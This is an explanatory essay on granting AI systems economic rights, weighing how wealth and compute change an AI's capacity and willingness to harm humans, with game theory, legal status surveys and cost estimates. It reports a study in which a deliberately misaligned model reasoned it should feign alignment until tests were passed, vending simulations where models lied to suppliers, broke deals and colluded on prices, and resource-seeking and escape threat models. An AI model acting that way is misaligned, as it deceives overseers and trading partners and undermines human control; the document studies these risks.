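# Economic Resources for AI Systems: Capacity to Harm Humans and the Risk of Conflict

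## Economic rights, resources and the capacity to harm

Economic rights would give AI systems the legal power to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. AI systems have none of these powers today. Some scholars propose granting them as a safety measure, because a party that gains from trade has a reason not to attack its trading partners. The same powers would let AI systems build up economic resources, meaning money, property, computing power and enforceable claims that a system can direct towards its own goals. AI systems might use those resources to buy influence, weapons or a more capable system.

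A simple trade shows the difficulty. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI system that is unusually good at modelling proteins and invents a vaccine. People who want the vaccine give the system compute in exchange, the processing power that AI systems need for training and running. The system may use this compute for any purpose. Suppose its goal is to find prime numbers, which Salib and Goldstein give as the goal of another imaginary system. The trade then leaves both the people and the system better off.

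The payment may well have made the system more able to harm people, because the compute can be used for more than prime numbers. The same processors could run extra copies of the system or search for weaknesses in the software of a power grid. Salib and Goldstein accept that wealth can increase an AI system's power, either directly, when the system buys data and compute to improve its own abilities, or indirectly, when it buys weapons or influence as people do.

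The payment may also have made the system less willing to harm people. A system that expects another commission next month would lose it by attacking its customers. It would also risk its savings, since wars destroy data centres and other property.

Capacity to harm is how much damage a system could do if it tried, and willingness is whether it has reason to try. A country with a large army and a profitable trade with its neighbour has plenty of capacity to harm that neighbour but little reason to do so. The payment in the vaccine bargain changes both the system's capacity and its willingness, probably in opposite directions, so judging whether the bargain was wise requires considering both. The payment also affects human willingness, because people who watch the system's savings grow may start to think about shutting it down while they still can.

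Willingness is also harder to observe than capacity. Testers can learn something about a system's capacity by setting it a hard task. They learn less about its willingness from good behaviour, because a system with bad intentions might behave well while that served it. Salib and Goldstein cite an Anthropic study in which researchers deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, one with goals its developers did not want, and put it through safety tests. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed. Because the researchers built the model to have a hidden goal, the study does not show how often this happens, but it does show that a clean record of small trades is weaker evidence of peaceful intent than it looks.

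### Contract, property and tort

A contract right lets a party make a promise that a court will enforce. If the customers in the vaccine case refuse to hand over the compute, the system can sue and the court can make them pay. A property right lets a party hold things, including money, and keep others from taking them. A tort right lets a party sue someone who wrongfully harms it or its belongings, even if the two have no contract. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or assault.) Lawyers call all three private law rights.

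The right to contract is of little use to an AI system that has no right to own property. Even if the court orders the customers to deliver the compute, the system's developer or a government can take it as soon as it arrives. A system that foresees this has no reason to design the vaccine.

Tort rights matter for a similar reason. If a customer may lawfully destroy an AI system, the customer's offers are closer to threats than to bargains. Salib and Goldstein point to early modern Portugal, where inquisitors targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort their wealth with the threat of inquisition. Victims had to surrender all their assets. Trade suffered for everyone, because lenders could not recover money from debtors in the Inquisition's prisons and foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all.

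These three rights are central, but the list is probably not complete. Enforcing a contract requires a fair hearing, so AI systems would also need some right to due process. Salib and Goldstein are unsure whether AI systems would need the right to sue over carelessness, as opposed to deliberate harm, if these systems turn out to be very good at taking precautions. They are much more confident in leaving out rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, which they think would probably make people less safe. They make no strong prediction about how the right to vote would affect safety.

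Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that developed it, and the owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it at will. These rules do not protect the vaccine bargain at any step. The owner can forbid it. If the owner allows it, the customers can take the vaccine and refuse to pay, without penalty. If they do pay, the owner can keep the compute, even after promising the system a share.

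However, private law rights have never been limited to humans. Almost every jurisdiction lets corporations make contracts, own assets separately from their shareholders, and sue and be sued in their own names. Salib and Goldstein rely on this precedent, which shows that courts can handle owners that are not people. The precedent is less informative about safety, because a corporation acts through directors and employees, who can go to prison and would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else. An AI system with a bank account could act without any such people.

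The argument for AI economic rights concerns human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, just as enforcing a corporation's contracts does not depend on whether the corporation is conscious. Salib and Goldstein say a system has a goal if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others, and their argument rests on how its behaviour responds to incentives. Other scholars favour AI rights on moral grounds, because AI systems may one day be able to suffer. They usually have in mind protections against harm, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted. A reader can accept either the safety case or the moral case without the other.

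### Why a system would want to be paid

Payment works as an incentive only if the system has a use for it that its owner did not choose. Developers of modern AI systems reward behaviour during training and hope that the system picks up the goal they had in mind, rather than writing the goal in line by line. Salib and Goldstein retell a well-known case in which developers trained a system to pilot a boat in the video game *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

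The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned early on that AI systems could be dangerous even if their goals sound harmless, as circling a lagoon does. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is the tendency to acquire resources and use them efficiently. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Self-Aware Systems, the organisation where Omohundro worked, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to get more of both, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has a reason to get them early, because it can then use them for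 longer and others can no longer take them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same means serve many ends. Compute and money are obvious candidates for such means. The system that looks for primes is an extreme case, since there are infinitely many primes and so it can always use another hour of processing.

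Not everyone accepts that this follows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow finds some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's present desires, but no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to make choices that gain it resources.

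This seems a fair correction to claims about all possible minds. It is less convincing for the systems that companies are likely to build, whose goals will not be random. Developers want systems that carry out long commercial tasks, and more compute and money help with most of those. There is little direct evidence on either side. Salib and Goldstein cite a benchmark on which several AI systems sought power in text-based adventure games, which is quite different from seeking it in an economy.

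If the chess robot does want money, economic rights let it earn money by selling its services to a chess club instead of stealing from a bank. They don't reduce how much money it wants or the range of things that money can buy.

### Three levels of power

How much a payment matters depends on what the system could already do without it. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes.

- **Low-power systems** are those that humans can reliably control, however far the system's interests diverge from theirs. Salib and Goldstein put present systems here, with GPT-4 as their example: if it did not do what people wanted, they could turn it off at once.
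- **Moderate-power systems** could resist but would risk losing. Such a system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, and an all-out conflict could still go badly for it. Salib and Goldstein expect abilities at roughly human level, with wide margins in both directions, and the class includes systems capable of serious cyberattacks or biological attacks.
- **High-power systems** could overpower humanity at little cost to themselves.

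The classes measure capacity, so a high-power system that was fond of people would still be high-power. Intelligence alone does not decide the class either. Salib and Goldstein allow that even a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might fall in the middle if defeating humanity would still require large sacrifices or if the system still needed things from people. A system that needs human labour has a reason to keep humans alive, but this affects its willingness to attack, not whether it would win. A system could conceivably defeat humanity easily and be poorer afterwards.

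### Why bargains fail without enforcement

The case for economic rights uses reasoning from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest example, an ordinary trade, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. If the deal never happens, each is left with 1, so the trade makes each better off by 2. Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs, in which the exact figures are only illustrative and the argument depends on their order.

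| What the two parties do | Payoffs without an enforceable contract | Payoffs with an enforceable contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | Buyer 3, seller 3 | Buyer 3, seller 3 |
| Buyer keeps the money, seller delivers | Buyer 5, seller 0 | Buyer 2, seller 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the goods | Buyer 0, seller 5 | Buyer 2, seller 2 |
| Neither performs | Buyer 1, seller 1 | Buyer 1, seller 1 |

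Without a contract, the buyer does better by keeping the money whether or not the seller delivers. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 5 by keeping the money and 3 by paying. If the seller does not deliver, the buyer gets 1 by keeping the money and 0 by paying. The seller can reason the same way about keeping the goods, so neither performs and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both performed.

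This is a prisoner's dilemma because each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both cheat than when both are honest. Mutual cheating is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its own choice alone. A buyer who switched to honesty while the seller still cheated would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because either party could move from 3 to 5 by cheating. Sensible parties who foresee this will not negotiate in the first place.

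An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. If one party performs and the other does not, the victim can sue, and the court will usually award the value of the promised performance. After the costs of the lawsuit, each party has a payoff of 2. The buyer then does better by paying, both if the seller delivers (3 against 2) and if the seller does not (2 against 1), and the same holds for the seller. Mutual performance becomes the only equilibrium, without either party having to care more about the other.

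Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and misaligned AI systems are like a buyer and seller without a contract, except that the danger is attack rather than cheating. A simple promise not to attack would not solve this problem, because a court can make a buyer pay for a delivery, but after a successful attack there may be no court left to hear the claim.

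## How AI systems could acquire and accumulate wealth

An AI system has savings to lose in a conflict only if it has earned money, held it and kept others from taking it. To become rich, it must also earn higher returns on that money than other owners earn on theirs. AI systems can already earn a little money. They cannot legally hold it in their own names, although several indirect arrangements come close to ownership.

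### Earning

Companies sell a great deal of AI work, but customers pay the developer and the AI system receives nothing. The best evidence on whether a system could earn money for itself comes from experiments in which an AI system runs a small business.

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The system, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, without disclosing this to Claudius.

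The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

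According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop did better in its second phase, when it moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Claudius now had access to the cost of each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second AI system as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the business may have recovered in spite of this second system. Models, tools and instructions all changed, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Claudius still needed a person to make its purchases.

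Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. A system operates a vending machine for a simulated year, coping with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and its score is the average of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the system starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 over the year.

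In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three AI models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

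These results suggest that current models can run a simple business at a profit, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence of how a model would behave under enforceable contracts. At least some of the broken agreements were price-fixing pacts, which a court would refuse to enforce, so the models were in the same position as the buyer and seller without a contract and behaved as game theory predicts. The results also don't show that a system could get rich this way. If the competitors started with the usual $500, the winner multiplied its money more than twentyfold, but it would not repeat that growth in a second year, because one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

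### Holding money under present law

Any money Claudius made would have belonged to a company. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that no court or jurisdiction has recognised an AI system as a legal person. The one possible exception is Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot named Sophia but never released supporting documents.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts bills to do so in 12 states since 2022, four of which have become law.

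- **Idaho (2022).** The statute provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. An added sentence protects the status of corporations, which the first draft had arguably abolished.
- **North Dakota (2023).** The bill began as a similar ban. Legislators amended it into a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes, and Liebman therefore does not class it with the Idaho and Utah laws.
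- **Utah (2024).** No governmental entity may grant legal personhood to an AI system or recognise it in one. The text in ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so a Utah court could not treat an AI system as a kind of corporation either.
- **Tennessee (April 2026).** "Person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, a software program or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

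A definition of "person" probably prevents an AI system from relying on any statute that gives rights to persons. It is less clear how a judge should apply the definition in a case that no statute covers. Alexander and Caviola expect little immediate effect from any of the four laws, because AI systems had no rights to lose. The laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases.

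A stricter proposal in Ohio, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property of any kind, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. The bill would also void any appointment of an AI system as a director or manager of a company. It is not law. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee considering Ohio's AI bills, and in late 2026 he told reporters that none of them was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.

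Oklahoma's House passed an AI personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill had advanced no further by April, the date of the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor has since talked of bringing back some of his ideas on AI. The Regulatory Review criticizes laws of this kind for closing the question permanently. That seems too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own laws.

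AI systems also lack legal personality in the European Union and the United Kingdom, although neither has banned it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Commission did not propose one, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patents Act, and that the AI system in the case was not a person. The decision concerned patents, but an AI system that claimed to own a bank account would face the same difficulty.

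### Companies, trusts and wallets

The easiest way for an AI system to control wealth indirectly is through an ordinary company. A person owns the company, the company owns the money, and the AI system makes the decisions. A court would almost certainly respect this arrangement, because nothing about the ownership is unusual. The system can use the money until the owner decides otherwise, which can happen at any time.

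The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for software to control a company that has no owner. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose founders can write its internal rules almost as they like. A corporation is less suitable because, in Delaware for example, its directors must be natural persons. The founder sets up an LLC, puts money into it, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern (2019) argues that this arrangement lets software make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, or come very close to doing so.

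A court might not accept such a company. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says that these structures already work, but grants that everything in law is open to dispute. One obvious dispute is over membership. The model statute that many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, and a court would have to decide whether the operating agreement can override this rule. A judge facing an injured plaintiff and a company with no people in it would have a strong motive to rule that the agreement cannot. The state bans on AI personhood do not settle whether such a company is valid, because the legal person here is the company. Alexander and Caviola point out that these laws leave open whether non-persons may run a corporation. The Ohio bill's rule on managers would close this gap.

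In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software can control companies and considered this dangerous. A company can move its registration from one jurisdiction to another quickly, and governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A ban in one jurisdiction would therefore achieve little. LoPucki expected such companies to be most successful in crime, because there would be no one to imprison. Bayern agrees that they would be very hard to prevent, since there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set up such a company. Controlling a company with software is harder in Britain, because every company there must have at least one human director, but that director can still follow a program's recommendations.

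A trust is less promising because a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, and an AI system lacks the legal rights needed to be either the trustee or the beneficiary. Many American states allow trusts for a purpose, such as caring for a pet, and a person could try to set one up to keep a particular AI system running. A court might well uphold it for a limited period. But the court could also remove any money beyond what the purpose requires, so the trust might pay for the system's electricity but would be a poor way to accumulate wealth. English courts are stricter and do not enforce most private trusts that have no human beneficiary.

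A system could also ask a person to hold money for it as a nominee. A court would treat the money as the nominee's own, and the system could not sue if the nominee spent it.

An AI system could control cryptocurrency without legally owning it. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and the network does not check whether the spender is human. A court would probably assign the money to whoever had deployed the system or funded the wallet, but if only the system knew the key, the court could not easily enforce its order.

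The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey put on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In the autumn, strangers created a cryptocurrency based on one of the bot's running jokes and sent it some of the coins. The bot promoted the coin, the price soared, and newspapers began to write about an AI millionaire. However, Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the wealth was legally his. Much of it was also on paper, since selling many of the coins at once would have lowered the price. Still, the bot became associated with millions of dollars through attention and gifts, without ever selling a service.

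Payment companies have begun to build tools that let software make purchases. Coinbase's x402 protocol, from 2025, lets a program pay for an online service in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds to each purchase a signed record of what the user has authorised. These protocols make it easier for an AI system to spend money, but they do not give it ownership of that money.

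### Keeping it

Money that a system holds through a person or a company is only as safe as that arrangement. The developer can also retrain or delete the system. Developers often replace their models, and current law has no rule that would let a retired model keep its savings or leave them to its successor. A system that expects to be switched off soon has little reason to save unless it can trust someone to spend the money on its goals afterwards.

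Claudius also had trouble dealing with customers. During the first phase of the shop, it told people for a time to pay into an account it had made up. In the second, a member of staff convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for his choice of name for the chief executive, and it announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to the job. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It was also ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered in January, until someone mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training the model to be helpful made it act more like a friend than a trader.

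Later models may be harder to fool. The system that lied to suppliers in the 2026 simulation does not seem easy to cheat. But a simulated supplier is a weaker opponent than the professional fraudsters a rich AI system would attract.

### How fast the share could grow

Suppose that a system, or many systems together, can earn money and keep it. Let their wealth start at a share *s* of all wealth and grow at a rate *a* each year, while all other wealth grows at a rate *h*. After *t* years the AI-held share is

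s·e^(at) / (s·e^(at) + (1 − s)·e^(ht))

The numerator is AI-held wealth and the denominator is all wealth. The number *e*, about 2.718, appears because growth is continuous. The ratio of AI-held wealth to other wealth grows by a factor of e^((a − h)t), so the AI-held share at time t depends on the starting share, the time elapsed and the gap between the two growth rates, a − h.

In an illustrative example, AI systems start with 0.1% of all wealth, and all wealth compounds continuously for 20 years. In a slow case, AI-held wealth grows at 5% a year and other wealth at 3%, and the AI share rises to about 0.15%. In a fast case, the rates are 30% and 5%. If total starting wealth is 1, AI-held wealth grows to 0.001 × e^6, or about 0.40, and other wealth grows to 0.999 × e^1, or about 2.72. The AI share is then 0.40 / 3.12, or about 13%.

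| Years | AI-held share, slow case | AI-held share, fast case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.15% | 13% |
| 30 | 0.18% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.27% | 99.6% |

AI systems would hold half of all wealth after about 28 years in the fast case and about 345 years in the slow case. In the fast case, their share would be about 1% after a decade, which could look harmless. Starting with a share ten times as large would bring the halfway point forward by nine years in the fast case and by more than a century in the slow case.

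The formula does not show whether other people get poorer. In the fast case, their wealth after 30 years is about four and a half times what it was at the start, though it is a smaller share of a much larger total.

It also assumes that the gap never changes, which is doubtful over decades. Once AI systems held most of the world's wealth, their wealth could hardly keep growing much faster than the world's total. People can also invest in whatever is making AI systems rich, such as data centres, which would raise *h*.

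### What would open the gap, and what would close it

Wealth grows through investment returns and earnings, and shrinks through spending and taxes. AI systems might have an advantage in spending, because they don't have to support children or pay for retirement. Suppose that AI systems and people both earn a 5% annual return, and that AI systems reinvest all of it while people spend three-fifths of theirs. AI-held wealth then grows at 5% a year and other wealth at 2%. With this difference in saving alone, AI systems would need about 230 years to go from 0.1% of all wealth to half, which is similar to the slow case.

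An AI system would not necessarily save what it earns. A system whose goal is to find prime numbers, for example, must at some point use its processors to search for them, and it cannot rent those processors to customers at the same time. How much it saves depends on how willing it is to delay the search.

To accumulate wealth quickly, an AI system needs much higher returns or large earnings from work. It can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. More importantly, unlike a human worker, it can run as many copies at once. If one copy earns a profit, a thousand copies might earn nearly a thousand times as much.

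But copying also makes it hard to stay profitable. Suppose that an hour of a system's work sells for $50 and costs $2 in computing power and electricity. Anyone who can run another copy has a reason to offer the same work for $45, and then someone else will charge $40, until the price is close to $2. If there are not enough chips for all these copies, the cost of renting chips rises towards the price of the work instead. In either case, the copy that does the work keeps very little, and most of the gain goes to customers through lower prices or to chip owners through higher rent.

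An AI system could prevent its copies from driving down its wages if it controlled how many of them existed, as a patent holder controls how many people may make an invention. Rival models that did nearly the same work would still undercut it. Competition among copies therefore makes wages a rather unreliable path to great wealth for AI systems, except for those that are much better than their rivals or already own the chips. This competition does not prevent AI systems from accumulating wealth through ownership.

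Repaying the cost of training would slow accumulation further. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive expects that systems with economic rights could demand wages, and that companies would then have to persuade them to hand back enough to cover training and running costs. A system that cost $1 billion to train and earned $100 million a year after running costs would need about 14 years to repay the debt at 5% interest. Customers would have moved to a newer model long before then. If the system earned $50 million a year or less, it could never repay the debt, because the interest alone would be $50 million a year.

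Guive sees this as an advantage for safety, because only an aligned system would choose to give its money to its creators, so companies would have a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. This seems too optimistic. A misaligned system might also repay its debts because it wanted a good credit record or feared a lawsuit, so a company that trains for repayment may get a system that repays but is still misaligned.

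Ordinary taxes on income and profits would also lower *a*, if legislators applied them to AI systems as they do to people and companies. Some proposals would go further and tax or cap AI wealth specifically.

### Whether early holdings last

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the distribution of resources shortly after the arrival of human-level AI could matter for a very long time. His argument starts from a simple model in which people produce future resources mostly with current ones, and whoever controls the current resources also controls the output. Owners who reinvest rather than spend gradually come to hold nearly everything. Their shares then stop changing. In the formula, *a* and *h* have become equal, and someone with 1% of the world's resources keeps 1% indefinitely.

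The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on the world today. Christiano's explanation is that people have always been the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. A merchant can leave a fortune to his grandson but cannot make him manage it carefully or share the merchant's values.

Human-level AI might remove this obstacle. If machines do almost all the work, value lies in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which their owners can control much more fully than they can control their descendants. An AI system might also preserve its goals and keep reinvesting for centuries, without relying on heirs who might squander the wealth. The simple model would then be roughly accurate, and a period in which shares shifted quickly could fix the distribution for a long time. Christiano worries that much of the shift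 might be towards machines with alien values, and that this could happen without any attack or other sudden disaster.

AI systems could gain a lasting share of wealth even if their wealth grew faster than everyone else's only for a time. In the fast case, the gap in growth rates lasts 20 years and then closes, which would leave them with 13% of all wealth, and on this model they would keep that share. Wages would not have to stay high either, since a few systems could earn well early, buy chips or land, and live on the rent after competition had driven wages down.

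Christiano calls the conclusion plausible but far from certain. Its weakest assumption is probably that property will stay secure. Governments have often broken up large fortunes through taxes, confiscation or war, and voters who saw AI systems acquire a tenth of the world's wealth might well demand that their governments do so again.

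## How money buys computing power and capability

If an AI system could keep its savings, it could spend them on compute, which, unlike most purchases, can increase what the system itself is able to do. The system could rent processors to run more copies of itself, pay for one copy to work longer on a single problem, or fund training and research that produce a more capable system. A budget of $1 million would pay for many copies or a lot of computation on single problems, but it would cover less than 1% of the cost of training a leading model.

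### More running copies

An agent-hour is an hour of work by one running copy. The number that a system can afford is

agent-hours = budget / cost per agent-hour

Some of the best recent evidence on the cost comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tested AI models on unsolved mathematical problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 14 solutions, including several to the same problem. Together they took 287 hours and cost $4,566, or about $16 an hour. Individual runs cost between $9 and $22 an hour.

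At $16 an hour, $1 million buys 62,500 agent-hours, or about 31 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The system could run seven copies day and night for a year, or 62,500 copies for one hour if a supplier had enough free processors.

The result depends heavily on the model. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, and its smaller models cost far less. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, according to Willison (2026). The table assumes that every model uses as many tokens in an hour as GPT-6 Astra did, so only the first row rests on measured costs.

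| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost per agent-hour | Agent-hours for $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $16 | 62,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $12.80 | 78,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.20 | 312,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.16 | 6,250,000 |

Extra copies add work of the same quality. Seven copies of Claudius could run seven shops, but each would probably give the same discounts. Copies are most useful for work that can be split into separate pieces, such as answering customers or searching thousands of programs for security flaws. They help less when each step depends on the one before. One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions took 84 hours, and a second copy would probably not have halved that time.

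The same $1 million is far less than the cost of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Later runs have probably cost much more, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of well over $500 billion in 2026, or about $1 million a minute, much of it on data centres. A modestly rich system could hire the equivalent of a small firm, but could not compete with the companies that build frontier models.

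### More computation on each problem

A user can let the same model use more tokens on a problem, so that it can try an approach, test the result and start again after a mistake. The user can also divide the tokens among several separate attempts and keep whichever succeeds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured what this buys in computer hacking. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens available for each attempt:

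success rate ≈ a + b·log₂(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about *b* percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times larger, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

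AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Twenty-five times as much as $60 is $1,500, an amount that a system with $1 million could pay more than 600 times.

The formula must break down at some point, if only because success rates cannot exceed 100%. AISI and the security firm Irregular, which ran similar tests, therefore also look at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts at hard tasks rarely succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a mistake it cannot recover from.

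AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures capability by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. For the newest models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so money may become more useful to an AI system as models improve.

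Extra tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests this is because a model often cannot check whether its medical advice is right, whereas it can run a program or test an attack and see whether it works.

Spending on compute may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with results on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where one of the cheaper runs got the best score. Two benchmarks are weak evidence of a general pattern, however, and defenders can also pay for simulated attacks on their own networks to find the flaws first.

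Real targets are also harder than simulated ones. The results of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on AISI's simulated networks were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. But AISI cautions that these networks lack some of the security features of real ones.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematical test that supplied the cost per agent-hour, FrontierMath Erdős, also gives some evidence on returns to spending. The research organisation Epoch AI ran it on 68 problems from Thomas Bloom's catalogue of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each problem, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours.

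Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other four models solved none. At a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 on average.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different software. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved 5 of the 68 problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Taken at face value, spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions.

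The comparison is imperfect because budgets and software varied between the later attempts, and Epoch AI tried some problems more often than others. Some of the money also went on solving the same problems again. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two original problems in all six attempts.

The original run also had a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published its prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software charged for it at a cheaper model's rates. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third problem, which the model had solved in the same run for $405. The correction cannot show how the model would have paced its work if it had seen its true balance. At actual prices and with nothing excluded, the original run solved three problems for about $37,000, and the remaining $180,000 or so added only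 two more.

Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. Two other problems were each solved in one attempt out of three. Repeated attempts seem to help with problems at the edge of a model's ability but do little for those well beyond it.

The test may understate what the money could buy in ordinary mathematics, because a Lean proof can be far longer than a written one. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

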